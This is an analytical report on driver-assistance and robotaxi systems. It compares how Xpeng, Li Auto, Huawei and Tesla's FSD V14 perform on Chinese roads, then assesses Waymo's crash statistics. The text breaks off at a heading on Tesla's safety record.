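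Xpeng spends about 300 million yuan ($41 million) a month on AI training, according to Electrek's *Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD* (2026). Three months of that spending would equal 31 per cent of the 2.91 billion yuan it reported for all research and development in the second quarter of 2026. Leaving a $200 lidar out of 30,000 cars a month would save $6 million, about 15 per cent of the monthly training bill.

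The version Xpeng presented on 27 August 2026 has 3.5 times as many parameters as the one before, and uses the past 30 seconds of driving to predict the next six seconds. 爱范儿's *小鹏新版 VLA 9 月实装* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the car in front made a U-turn and briefly left a gap behind it. A network that uses only the current images might drive into the gap. The test car waited because the earlier images showed a turn still in progress. The cameras had already recorded that information, so the car didn't need another sensor to get it.

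Two other demonstrations show rare situations. In one, the car drove onto a ferry from a dock without lane markings, stopped behind the car in front and drove off with the other traffic after the crossing. In the other, it slowed for a branch hanging over a mountain road and looked for a way around it. 爱范儿 contrasts these with a Tesla on FSD version 14.3.7 that drove up a parking garage from the second floor to the sixth and headed for the wire mesh at the edge before its owner took over. But Xpeng chose its videos, and the Tesla incident became news because the car failed, so the contrast is weak evidence of which system is better.

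To find rare clips, Xpeng starts with a problem that a user or tester has reported. Engineers search the company's database for scenes with a similar meaning and train on those. Tesla finds some of its clips by building a detector in advance for each kind of event, which Xpeng's method avoids. But Xpeng's method works only if someone has reported the problem and the database already contains similar scenes.

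The best evidence of the effect comes from a smaller, distilled version called VLA Lite. In September 2026, Xpeng began sending it to cars with a single Turing chip, without changing their sensors or computer. By late November, takeovers per 100 km on small roads had fallen by 28 per cent, according to 运营商财经网's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026), so the cars drove 39 per cent farther between takeovers. A hundredfold improvement, roughly what FSD needed in mid-2025 to reach Level 4, would take 14 such updates in a row.

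The 28 per cent fall is Xpeng's own figure, given without the underlying rate. It counts takeovers of all kinds, so some of the fall could reflect smoother driving rather than fewer dangerous mistakes. Owners also used the system for more of their city driving after the update. The true improvement was larger if they began using it on harder streets, but smaller if they had just come to trust it more.

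Xpeng also says the August version is more than 20 times safer in simulation and testing. That figure is for the full network, while the 28 per cent fall in takeovers on the road is for Lite, so the two don't contradict each other. But the gap between them is a good reason to wait for road data on the full version.

Xpeng's older cars have the same problem as Tesla's HW3 cars. Many of them, including the original P7+, use two Nvidia Orin-X chips, which cannot run the full network. In August, 何 (2026) reported in *又跳票？何小鹏：第四季度发布第二代VLA双Orin* that the distilled version for these cars would arrive only in the fourth quarter, and asked in the headline whether Xpeng had missed its date again. Xpeng now plans to release it to the first of these cars in December 2026 and to the rest in early 2027. The company has had to redesign the vision encoder and fit the network to a chip with different memory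 and response times.

### Li Auto with the same lidar

Li Auto started later than Xpeng. Its December 2023 update began to replace hand-written rules with learned planning, according to recodechinaai. In October 2024 it gave owners of its better-equipped cars an end-to-end network that worked alongside a vision-language model. The end-to-end network ran on one Orin-X chip and produced the car's path. The vision-language model, which had about 2.2 billion parameters, ran more slowly on the other chip and advised on scenes that needed interpretation, such as a bus lane with restricted hours.

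In this arrangement, the advice has to pass through an interface and can arrive late. Li Auto's VLA, which reached customers in the second half of 2025, combined the two networks. Lang Xianpeng, who then led the company's self-driving work, defended the design that December as "the best model solution for autonomous driving", in a post quoted in Longport's *XPeng and Li Auto fiercely debate VLA*. He also argued that companies ultimately compete on the whole system, including the data and the car as well as the network.

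The clearest figure for Li Auto predates its VLA. In 2025, version 13 of its end-to-end software, trained on 10 million clips, reportedly increased the distance between takeovers by 30 per cent. That means 23 per cent fewer takeovers over the same distance, slightly less than Xpeng's later improvement. Li Auto delivered the software as an update to existing cars, so their lidar, cameras and chips did not change.

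### Huawei with more lidar

Huawei supplies carmakers with sensors, computers and software together. Over the same period, it added hardware to its cars. The first Aito M9 had one lidar, and the 2025 version has up to four. Huawei's software changed more gradually than its competitors'. It introduced an end-to-end design with ADS 3 in 2024, but recodechinaai describes ADS 4, the 2025 version, as a mixture of neural networks, detailed maps and written rules. ADS 4 reportedly has 20 million lines of code. Tesla's version 12 has perhaps 3,000 lines for control, but Huawei's total probably covers much more than control.

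recodechinaai nevertheless rated Huawei's system the best on Chinese roads in December 2025, and doubted that any purely end-to-end system was on sale in the country. As with Tesla's version 12, the amount of hand-written code was a poor guide to how well the car drove.

Huawei introduced ADS 5 in April 2026 and changed how it trains the system. The other drivers in its simulator now learn too, which Huawei compares to moving from a single-player game to an online one, according to 快科技's *全国第一！华为乾崑智驾里程突破137亿公里* (2026). If the test car pushes into a gap, the others can brake, hold their position or push back. This could teach a network to give way and negotiate, which the replayed traffic in AlpaSim cannot do. But the simulated drivers may settle on habits that real drivers don't share.

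| | Xpeng | Li Auto | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 2024 to 2026 | removed | kept on better-equipped cars | increased from one to as many as four on the M9 |
| Main software change | VLA without a language step | VLA replacing two networks | more learned planning, with written rules kept |
| Reported effect | 28% fewer takeovers on small roads (late 2026) | 23% fewer takeovers (2025) | no comparable takeover figure |

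Systems from Xpeng, Huawei and Li Auto led P3's April 2026 benchmark, with Huawei's first. The three companies had changed their sensors in different directions, but all had moved towards larger networks and more training data, so software is the likelier cause of their shared improvement. Huawei's first place is consistent with lidar helping too, but its narrow lead in ordinary driving doesn't establish how much.

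### He Xiaopeng's bet

He Xiaopeng, Xpeng's chief executive, has been unusually open about the gap with Tesla. After driving FSD version 14.2 in Silicon Valley in late 2025, he called it "near-Level 4", according to Teslarati's *Xpeng CEO*. He then made a bet with his self-driving team. If Xpeng's VLA performed as well in China by 30 August 2026 as FSD 14.2 did in Silicon Valley, he would build a Chinese canteen there, and if it didn't, Liu would face a "punishment".

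The target became less clear in April. He told reporters at the Beijing motor show that Xpeng aimed "to fully outperform Tesla's FSD in the Chinese market by August" (Ian, 2026, *XPeng CEO reiterates goal to surpass Tesla's self-driving in China by August*). This was potentially much easier than the original target, because the FSD available in China was older than 14.2 and less adapted to local roads.

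In June Liu told Electrek that Xpeng had caught up with FSD version 13 and could match version 14 before the end of summer. Version 13 had come out in December 2024, so by its own account Xpeng was about 18 months behind. Matching version 14 by the end of August would have cut the lag to about 11 months. *FSD入华七年终落地 本土智驾从跟跑到并跑* (2026), published in the magazine 汽车族 that same month, said that a gap remained but could now be closed.

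Xpeng presented its new version three days before the deadline, but customers began to receive it only in September, so their cars were still running older software on 30 August. Xpeng does not appear to have announced a result, but on the public evidence, He Xiaopeng did not meet the target. 华尔街见闻 thought that driver takeovers in customers' cars would be more informative than the outcome of the bet.

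A fair test would have required little driving. Volunteers reported about 1,640 miles between critical takeovers on FSD 14.2. Xpeng would have needed to drive about 4,900 miles (7,900 km) without a critical takeover to show with 95 per cent confidence that its system was at least as good. Ten cars could drive that in a week. It would be harder to agree on which Chinese roads are as difficult as those in Silicon Valley and which takeovers count as critical.

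### Tesla's kilometres and Huawei's

Owners had driven 18.34 billion km with Huawei's system switched on by 26 November 2026, according to 快科技's *靳玉志：华为乾崑智驾ADS累计行驶里程超183亿公里* (2026). The total for Tesla's FSD was probably about 24 billion km by then. It rose from 8.2 billion miles in February to more than 10 billion in May, and at a slightly faster rate it would have reached 15 billion miles (24 billion km) by late November.

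Tesla's total is a third larger than Huawei's, but the two are not directly comparable as measures of experience. Tesla's total covers FSD but not the simpler Autopilot. Huawei's total covers 62 models from 26 brands, with several versions of ADS that differ in sensors and abilities. Both totals also combine old and new software, so much of each comes from systems the companies have since replaced.

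The time it takes to drive a kilometre can also vary widely. If Huawei's cars averaged 40 km/h and Tesla's 60, Huawei would have about 460 million hours of driving to Tesla's 400 million, even though Tesla's cars have covered more distance. Congested city streets also usually have more pedestrians and scooters per hour. Neither company publishes its average speed, so we can't tell from the totals which fleet has met more hazards.

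Comparisons of how many owners use the systems have similar problems. In October the car blogger 陈震同学 (2026) pointed out that Huawei and Xpeng publish the share of eligible users who are active in a month, while Tesla's figure of 1.74 million counts paid subscriptions and purchases. Some of those buyers live in countries where the full system isn't available.

Many people in China doubted Huawei's mileage count because the total on its website kept rising when the page was offline. Jin Yuzhi, who runs Huawei's car-technology business, said the page used an animation to smooth the jumps between updates, according to 快科技's *华为高管：L4商用2028年实现 今年年底乾崑智驾里程将破200亿公里* (2026). The growth is plausible, since the total rose by about 5.5 billion km between mid-July and late November, or roughly 21 km a day for each of some two million cars.

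Training uses only a tiny part of such a fleet's driving. At 40 km/h, Xpeng's 100 million clips would cover about 33 million km, less than 0.2 per cent of Huawei's total. Which clips are chosen probably matters more than collecting another billion kilometres of driving.

### Why the Chinese systems were behind

The Chinese makers' later start is the simplest explanation for the gap. 汽车族 reports that advanced driver assistance hardly existed in China in 2019, when Tesla was already collecting recordings from its cars. Xpeng introduced an end-to-end network only a few months after Tesla did, but a company can copy an architecture much faster than it can build up years of selected clips, simulators and tests. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink even without better sensors, and Liu's account of Xpeng's progress suggests it did.

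Limited computing power for training probably contributed. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 Xpeng reported a training capacity of 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion operations a second. Tesla completed a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a capacity of roughly 50 exaflops, at the end of 2024. Companies calculate these figures differently, so the fivefold difference is approximate. Based on Waymo's experiments, five times the computing power would justify a network 2.8 times as large and twice as many training examples.

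But the ranking of the Chinese makers suggests that export controls are not the main cause. US sanctions have restricted Huawei more severely than Xpeng or Li Auto, yet its system was the strongest of the three. Xpeng's president, Brian Gu, has described Tesla's arrival in China as a chance for local companies to measure themselves against better-resourced American ones, Fortune (2025) reported. Those resources include money and engineers as well as chips, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects.

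Supporting many models causes delays. Cameras sit at different heights and angles on different cars, brakes respond differently, and every new chip requires more work, as Xpeng's Orin-X owners have found. In November 2025, Momenta had contracts for more than 160 models but only about 500,000 cars on the road, or about 3,000 per model. But Huawei supported more models than Xpeng and did better, so the number of models cannot explain much of the gap. It better explains why some owners get new software a year after others.

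The makers also chose to sell features early. recodechinaai describes carmakers cutting prices while adding features, and advertising systems as "Level 2.99" although the driver remains responsible. Chinese companies long competed over how many cities their systems covered. A manager who wants to open another hundred cities will have engineers work more on ordinary junctions and local traffic lights, and less on cases like a wreck across two lanes at night. Dongchedi found this pattern in July 2025, when cars that could handle normal traffic failed its staged accidents.

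The late start and this choice of priorities together fit the evidence best. Limited computing power probably contributed too, but its effect hasn't been measured. A lack of sensors explains very little, because most of the Chinese cars had more of them than a Tesla. Other carmakers seem to accept that the software has become competitive. *XPeng shops its self-driving tech to automakers* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen already licenses Xpeng's software and that Xpeng is now looking for more customers, while Tesla has found none for FSD.

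### Huawei's case for more sensors

Huawei thinks lidar is still necessary even with better software. At the May 2026 launch of new Aito M9 models, a Huawei executive said the company combines several kinds of sensor to outperform the human eye, according to 网通社's *华为乾崑智驾累计辅助驾驶里程突破120亿公里，总行驶里程达354亿公里* (2026). Krafcik and Dolgov set the same goal for driverless cars.

Falling prices strengthen this argument. A $200 lidar that lasts 200,000 km would add a tenth of a cent per kilometre. If a serious crash costs $500,000 in all, the lidar would pay for itself by preventing one every 500 million km. Huawei's owners already drive that far in about 12 days with the system on, so even a benefit too small for any road test to detect could justify the sensor.

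Huawei's published safety figures don't show how large the benefit is. The company says its cars go 6.02 times as far between accidents as the average Chinese driver when ADS is driving, and 3.21 times as far when a person drives with its active safety features on. Huawei estimated the average itself, as IT之家's *华为乾崑智驾累计辅助驾驶里程突破180亿公里* (2026) notes, and its cars are newer and more expensive than most.

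Dividing one figure by the other removes some of those differences and gives ADS an advantage of about 1.9 times over people driving similar cars. But both cases involve the same lidar, so the ratio measures how the software performs under supervision, not how much the sensor contributes. The ratio also favours ADS if owners use it mostly on highways.

Huawei also says its system has actively avoided 7.18 million possible collisions. Its cars have driven 50.87 billion km in total, so that is one every 7,100 km, or more than three per car. Ordinary drivers crash far less often, so most of these events would probably have ended harmlessly anyway. To support its case for lidar, Huawei could replay the same events without the lidar data and publish how many collisions its software would still have avoided.

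## Tesla's system on Chinese roads

Xpeng, Huawei and Li Auto trained their systems on the roads where their customers drive. Tesla trained FSD mostly on North American roads, then released it in China in cars with the same type of cameras and computer as in North America. If FSD makes mistakes in Shanghai that it doesn't make in California, the most likely cause is what its network has learned, although Chinese streets could also require more capable sensors.

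### Recordings that can't leave the country

Chinese law requires companies to process driving data inside China, as MacroPolo's *Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. The government worries about security, since a car that enters a military site films it. In October 2021 Tesla completed a data centre in Shanghai as part of its plan to keep data from all its mainland cars in the country, according to 林's *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (2026).

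Tesla's large training clusters are in the United States. According to MacroPolo, Tesla must choose between training abroad with better computers but worse data and training in China with better data but worse computers. Musk complained on an earnings call in January 2025 that China would not let the recordings leave the country and the American government would not let Tesla train in China.

Tesla normally improves FSD by sending recordings of its failures back to the American clusters. The rules block this for recordings made in China, though they don't stop Tesla from bringing a finished network into the country. On the same call Musk said Tesla was instead using internet videos of Chinese streets and building what they showed into its simulator. He named bus lanes as one of the biggest difficulties, because many are closed to cars only at certain hours.

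Internet video is a poor substitute for a fleet's recordings. A typical clip shows the view from one camera, without steering or pedal data, so Tesla has to infer what the driver did from how the picture moves. Such clips may still be enough to train a simulator. A company can also paint Chinese markings on a test track and record every camera and control, but it has to know in advance which situations to stage.

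Musk's claim in July 2025 that Tesla had come top in Dongchedi's tests without local data is plausible. Most of the hazards in the tests were physical, and an unlit wreck looks much the same in Texas as in China. The tests were a much weaker measure of knowledge of Chinese traffic law, and the Model 3 still strayed into a bicycle lane during them.

### Seven fines in Beijing

Tesla sent its first city-driving software to Chinese buyers of the FSD package on 25 February 2025. Chinese reviewers call it V13. That month the car blogger Chen Zhen (陈震) tested it in Beijing and received seven traffic fines, according to 快科技's *别太相信系统了！一博主测试特斯拉FSD时闯红灯被记6分罚200* (2026). In March Tesla offered all eligible owners a free month but suspended the offer before the month was over.

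Fines are useful evidence because they don't depend on whether the reviewer likes the car. But they are a bad measure of how often the car breaks the law, because the total also depends on how many enforcement cameras it passes.

By June 2026 Tesla was testing V14 in China on a small scale. Musk shared a video of a Tesla driving a cliff road near Chongqing without the driver taking over. The unmarked carriageway was less than three metres wide, which leaves a 1.9-metre-wide car at most 55 centimetres on each side. 汽车族 pointed out that the road was simple in one respect, because no scooters shot out and no pedestrians crossed. Driving it well takes precise control but very little knowledge of China.

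### The release of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Tesla began sending a version of V14 to owners in mainland China. According to 爱范儿's *64000 元的 FSD V14 入华实况* (2026), it corresponds to version 14.3.8 abroad, so it is one generation behind the version 15 that some Americans already have. The package costs 64,000 yuan, about $9,500.

Tesla's system in China runs only on some models with the AI4 computer, not on HW3 cars. It remains driver assistance, and the driver must take over at highway toll stations. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) notes that the release does not prove Tesla has the broader approval it wants.

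China has also tightened its rules for driver assistance. If a driver's hands are off the wheel for more than a minute, the system must warn the driver and slow down or pull over, according to the Miami Herald's *China catching up to US on autonomous driving tech, experts warn*. 阿哲试驾日记 (2026) reported in *车主分享特斯拉FSD V14疾驰模式体验* that one owner liked V14 better than V13 but complained about having to keep touching the wheel.

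### What carried over

Reviewers drove through the first night, several of them livestreaming, and largely agreed that the car manoeuvred well. 快科技's *多名博主实测特斯拉FSD V14* (2026) collects their verdicts. One praised how accurately the car judged distance when passing through gaps with only centimetres on either side. Another liked its three-point turns and how it competed with other cars for space. A tester quoted by 定焦One's *迟到的FSD，还能搅动中国汽车市场吗？* (2026) saw almost no pointless lane changes, and the car adjusted its path in time when a parked vehicle suddenly pulled out.

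Guangzhou was a harder test, with narrow streets full of bicycles and electric scooters. In *广州实测特斯拉FSD V14.3 一个多小时试驾*, 小丹尼 (2026) describes driving there for over an hour. He found the car steady and smooth, but too timid around two-wheelers. He pressed the accelerator three times to get it moving. He braked only once, when the car passed its destination and looped back.

The network seemed able to interpret the movement of road users it had rarely encountered in such numbers, but it was worse at anticipating them. *FSD V14实测选道错误红绿灯漏识别，本地化适配成重中之重* (smoothY蓝波, 2026) reports that the car braked hard three times in a row on one stretch of road as scooters came out from the side, and attributes this to a lack of Chinese data. The Tesla reacted quickly enough each time, but a local driver would have slowed down beforehand and needed less distance to stop. A car braking at 8 metres per second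 squared needs 7.7 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but only 3.0 metres from 25 km/h.

### What didn't carry over

Reviewers complained most about Tesla's system breaking or misinterpreting local rules. Several of these rules are misleadingly similar to American ones.

| Situation | Rule in China | American counterpart | What reviewers saw V14 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid white line between lanes | no lane changes | a single solid line usually only discourages them | change lanes across it |
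| Left-turn waiting area | cars turning left move up into the junction before their own light turns green | hardly exists | fail to enter it |
| Right turn on a round red light | allowed if the car gives way | allowed in most places after a full stop | stop and sometimes stay there |
| Timed bus lane | closed to cars at posted hours | found in some cities | drive in it |
| Variable lane | the permitted direction changes during the day | some reversible lanes | fail to recognise it |

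The right turn is the exception, because Teslas in America routinely turn right on red. The car may have learned to stop first from American driving, but that wouldn't explain why it then waits. It may misread Chinese traffic lights, which often combine round lamps and arrows, or Tesla may have made the Chinese version more cautious. Either would be a different problem from not having learned the rule.

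Navigation errors may also partly explain why the car crosses solid lines. smoothY蓝波 found that it often chose the wrong lane and tried to correct this only when it detected the arrow painted on the road. He couldn't tell whether Tesla or its map supplier, Baidu, was to blame. Lane lines in Chinese cities usually become solid shortly before a junction. A car that detects the error 50 metres from the stop line at 50 km/h has 3.6 seconds left, and changing lanes there is likely to mean crossing a solid line. Even if the software had learned the rule perfectly, the car would then have to break it or miss the turn.

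Some failures were more serious than breaches of etiquette. smoothY蓝波 also reported that the car missed traffic lights and, on a left turn, failed to recognise a barrier arm and tried to drive through it. 快科技 reports that a tester from the car channel 42号车库 received six penalty points and a 200-yuan fine for running a red light, the first in his career. Red lights and barriers mean the same in both countries, so unfamiliar law can't explain these mistakes.

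Reviewers disagreed about how much had changed since V13. *特斯拉FSD V14上海复杂路口实测，认路能力大幅提升* (试驾小分队, 2026) found that V14 now picked the correct lane at many of Shanghai's difficult junctions, and the owner who disliked touching the wheel said his car no longer broke the law. But Chen Zhen thought V14 was fiercer and otherwise about the same, and 爱范儿 saw no essential difference in how the two versions understood Chinese traffic rules.

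American volunteers' reports suggest that V14 drives much better than earlier versions in the United States. If the reviewers who saw little change in China are right, this large improvement in general driving did very little to help the system follow Chinese conventions. More American data would be unlikely to help either, and it could make the system worse at handling solid lines because it includes many drivers crossing them legally.

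爱范儿 attributes much of the line-crossing to the car's pursuit of speed. V14 has four driving-style settings, ranging from "sloth" to one called "Mad Max" in English. A car may detect a solid line and cross it anyway because its training rewarded making progress more than following lane markings. Testing the same route on the gentlest and most aggressive settings would help show whether the car crosses lines because it fails to recognise them or their meaning, or because it prioritises speed, but no reviewer seems to have done this.

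### Scrapes at walking pace

The most widely shared clips of the first weekend showed cars hitting things while reversing. A Model Y that Chen Zhen had borrowed reversed by itself on a narrow road and bent a low white guardrail with its right rear corner. Owners also filmed cars backing into low flower beds beside irregular parking spaces.

A sensing problem may have caused these collisions. Teslas no longer have ultrasonic sensors, so the network must infer from camera images which small blocks of space around the car are occupied. 爱范儿 argues that this works poorly for objects that sit below the bumpers and have little visible texture. Ultrasonic sensors don't need texture because they measure distance by timing an echo.

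The car had used the same cameras to pass through gaps with a few centimetres of clearance, so they can evidently measure short distances when they have a good view. Ultrasonic sensors have blind spots too, and can miss a kerb that lies below their beam. Software may also have contributed, because a car that approaches a guardrail forwards often films it before backing towards it, and the software could store the guardrail's position. One test would be to put striped tape on the guardrail and repeat the manoeuvre. If the car then stopped, the guardrail's surface had probably been too plain for the cameras to judge its distance.

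爱范儿 points out that V13 rarely attempted such manoeuvres, which hid the weakness. Better software therefore exposed a possible limit of the sensors. A software change could still fix the problem by preventing the car from reversing where the system can't detect whether the space is free.

### Drives against Huawei and Xpeng

Direct comparisons appeared within days. In *特斯拉FSDV14老城区挑战华为ADS5*, 每日新鲜视 (2026) tested a Model Y against an Aito M9 with Huawei's ADS 5 on a 44-kilometre loop of Zhengzhou. Both cars drove in rain during the evening rush hour, on their most aggressive setting. The route began in an underground car park and included narrow old streets, elevated roads and an expressway. The Aito had six lidars and the Tesla had none, so the rain might have revealed differences in how their sensors performed. The tester promoted the video without revealing the result and published no takeover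 count with it.

The channel whose tester ran the red light also tested V14 against ADS 5 at night on its own difficult route. By day it compared V14 with 12 Chinese systems and with human drivers, according to 42号车库's *特斯拉FSD v14正式入华，42Mark智驾科目三夜战华为ADS5* (2026). This could be the most useful of the early comparisons because it covers so many systems on the same roads, but its written summary contains no takeover counts either.

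For Xpeng there is only an owner's impression. *小鹏车主实测特斯拉FSD V14，压线变道走公交车道遇复杂路况停车不动* (人间百味集, 2026) describes an Xpeng driver who tried a friend's Tesla. The Tesla drove in bus and bicycle lanes and came to a complete stop in complicated traffic, and he concluded that Xpeng's VLA suited Chinese roads better. He had no reason to be neutral, and he did not report a comparable drive in his own car.

These are a few drives by reviewers, too few to show much about the system's reliability even if the takeovers were counted carefully. Suppose one system needs a takeover every 20 km on average and another every 40 km. On a single 44-kilometre loop, the worse system has a 38 per cent chance of needing no more takeovers than the better one. The count also depends on what qualifies as a takeover. The Guangzhou drive had one takeover if only braking counts, and four interventions if pressing the accelerator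 counts too.

Zhan Kun, who leads work on Li Auto's foundation models, rated Tesla's technology more highly than these first drives might suggest. In June 2026 he said that Tesla's was the only system in China to have reached the global first rank, 定焦One reports. He was presumably judging how FSD performed on roads it had been trained on.

### A local rule is not a rare event

A left-turn waiting area and a mattress falling off a truck may be equally unfamiliar to a network trained in America, but cars driving in China can collect examples of the waiting area much faster. Suppose 50,000 Teslas there each drive 40 km and pass one waiting area a day. Together they record 50,000 examples of waiting areas daily. If a certain kind of accident happens once every million kilometres, the same fleet encounters it twice a day and needs 68 years to collect 50,000 examples.

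Unusual hazards and local traffic rules also demand different kinds of generalisation. A driver who has never seen a mattress on a freeway can still work out that it is better not to hit it. But drivers can't tell from the look of a bus lane that cars may use it at ten o'clock and not at eight, because the rule is a convention that even a very good foreign driver has to learn. V14's trouble with Chinese lanes is therefore weak evidence about how it would cope with a rare accident. Its smooth driving among Guangzhou's scooters is somewhat better evidence, but scooters are common there and the drive included no accident.

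Evidence from South Korea suggests that the problem is not unique to China. The country's expressway operator tested FSD on the Gyeongbu Expressway and found that, on its aggressive setting, the car crossed solid white lines and tried to enter the bus lane, 爱范儿 reports. Korean owners have also described the car scraping its wheels and failing to detect low posts when parking. If Tesla was free to train on Korean recordings, access to local data alone was not enough to prevent these errors.

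Tesla's system faces a technical obstacle in China because it can't reliably recognise red lights there. Musk, however, told shareholders on 3 December that unsupervised FSD could be running worldwide in 2027, and that the main obstacle would then be regulators rather than the technology.

### How the car could learn the rules

Local training should fix some of these faults quickly. Nearly all Chinese drivers use left-turn waiting areas correctly, so a network could learn them by imitation. It could also learn where scooters tend to appear and how firmly to edge forward at a crowded crossing, which is difficult to write down. Tesla could import its American network and adjust part of it in a Chinese data centre, which takes far less computing power than training a whole network there. Gao and colleagues corrected openpilot's steering in a similar way, though adapting to a new country is a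 much larger task.

Imitation works less well for rules that people often break because, as Lu Guangquan warned after the Dongchedi tests, the network would pick up drivers' bad habits too. Tesla could leave clips with violations out of the training data or penalise violations in simulation. Both methods need a program that can recognise a violation, so somebody would still have to write the rule down.

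Engineers could instead program the rule into the car, as a check on each path the network proposes. This works well for bus-lane hours if the map is correct. Solid lines are harder because, as with Elluswamy's puddle, the rule needs exceptions, for instance when a broken-down truck blocks the lane. A written rule also doesn't help if the car fails to detect the line or the red light.

A language model may have already learned the Chinese traffic code from its training text, and could read a sign that gives a bus lane's hours. According to *2025年中国智能驾驶榜诞生* (天天值得买, 2026), a consumer blog that cites no tests, Li Auto's vision-language model can recognise variable lanes and Chinese notices. Such a model is slow, but a car usually has several seconds to read a bus-lane sign. The car might still disobey the code, because the network would also have to connect the written rule to the paint on the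 road and give the rule more weight than saving time.

The most likely remedy is to use local recordings to teach the system driving habits and explicit rules to teach it the law. 爱范儿 expects the next two or three months to be the real test of V14 in China. If the wrong-lane errors and bus-lane fines largely disappear in that time without any change to the cars, the cause was software. The scrapes while reversing could well continue after those problems are fixed.

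### Chinese systems abroad

The reverse experiment would be to put Huawei's or Xpeng's software on American or European roads. A network that had learned from Chinese drivers would probably turn right on red illegally in Germany, which forbids the turn unless a green-arrow sign or signal allows it. The network might still brake as smoothly as it does in China.

Little public evidence exists to test this. An American rule on connected vehicles keeps Chinese self-driving companies out of the United States, according to MacroPolo. Chris Liu, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Miami Herald that data rules in Europe push Chinese carmakers towards foreign suppliers of driving systems. General Motors similarly works with Momenta in China. Such partnerships let carmakers buy a system already trained on local roads instead of adapting one from elsewhere. They also leave Tesla as almost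 the only company whose driving software reviewers can compare on both American and Chinese streets.

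## Driverless taxis: Waymo and Tesla

In every road test described so far, a person at the wheel could correct the car, so most of its mistakes ended in a takeover rather than a crash. Tesla owners on version 14 drove about 1,950 miles between critical takeovers in June 2026, which is tolerable if the driver is paying attention. Waymo's driverless taxis drove about 4 million miles a week that spring. At Tesla's rate of critical takeovers, they would have got into about 2,000 dangerous situations a week with no driver to take over.

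### How many miles a safety claim needs

Serious crashes are so rare that a clean record may just be luck. If they happen independently at an average rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

*P* = exp(−*λn*),

which falls to 5 per cent when *λn* is about 3. A company whose cars have driven *n* miles without a serious crash can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

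American roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, or one every 79 million miles. To show that its cars do no worse, a company needs about 240 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, it needs about 375 million miles, and if two occur, about 500 million. Injury crashes are much more common, so evidence about them builds up faster. Waymo estimates that an average driver on the streets its taxis use has an injury crash every 265,000 miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show that its cars do no worse on injuries.

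### Waymo's record with lidar, radar and cameras

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92 million of these miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

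| Kind of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to stop another from hitting it from behind.

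Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers is difficult because their crashes are recorded differently. American rules require Waymo to report any contact that causes damage or injury, whereas the human figures come from police reports, which miss most small bumps. Waymo therefore compares only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. It assumes that police reports miss 32 per cent of injury crashes and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The airbag figures have no such correction and also show a reduction of 82 per cent. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and excludes freeways.

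### What the critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, an article by David Zipper of MIT quoted in the blog post *More On Robotaxis* (2026), collects several objections to the claim that they are safer. Henry Liu, who studies self-driving technology, told Zipper that Waymo controls which information it shares and that its cars mostly drive on streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less. He would like controlled experiments. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

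The objection about slow streets matters less for Waymo's own comparison, because its figures for human drivers come from similar streets in the same counties. It is a serious objection to applying the 82 per cent figure to freeways or small towns. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crash reports, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, though they have to rely on the company's own count of its miles.

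Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Tesla's crash figures, objects that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without a passenger, so there are fewer people in them to injure. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries. It can't explain the equal reduction in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

Another possible distortion is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. A study of insurance claims, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with human driving in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of cars of any age, the figures were 88 and 92 per cent, so the age of the cars made little difference.

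*More On Robotaxis* argues that robotaxis should be compared with professional drivers. It cites a 2006 New York study in which taxi and livery drivers crashed a third less often than other drivers. If the same were true in Waymo's cities, the company's reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82 to about 73 per cent. In July 2026, Hunter College published a report that found Waymo's rate of serious crashes to be 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers, but it withdrew the analysis within days because of discrepancies in the city's data.

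Independent researchers have found a smaller safety benefit than Waymo has. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven only 6.3 million miles there by September 2025, months after the study period ended, so the Austin result probably rests on few crashes. The institute also counted minor crashes, which may be harder for Waymo to avoid if other drivers cause them.

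Waymo's record on deaths is still too short to judge. In their first 127 million miles, its cars were in two fatal crashes but weren't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this was a higher rate per mile than American drivers have. That is true, but a fleet of average drivers would have had a nearly even chance of at least two deaths over that distance. The comparison also counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo car against Waymo, while the national rate counts each death only once, however many vehicles crash. Koopman thinks a clear answer will take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it doesn't have enough miles yet.

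### Tesla's record with cameras alone

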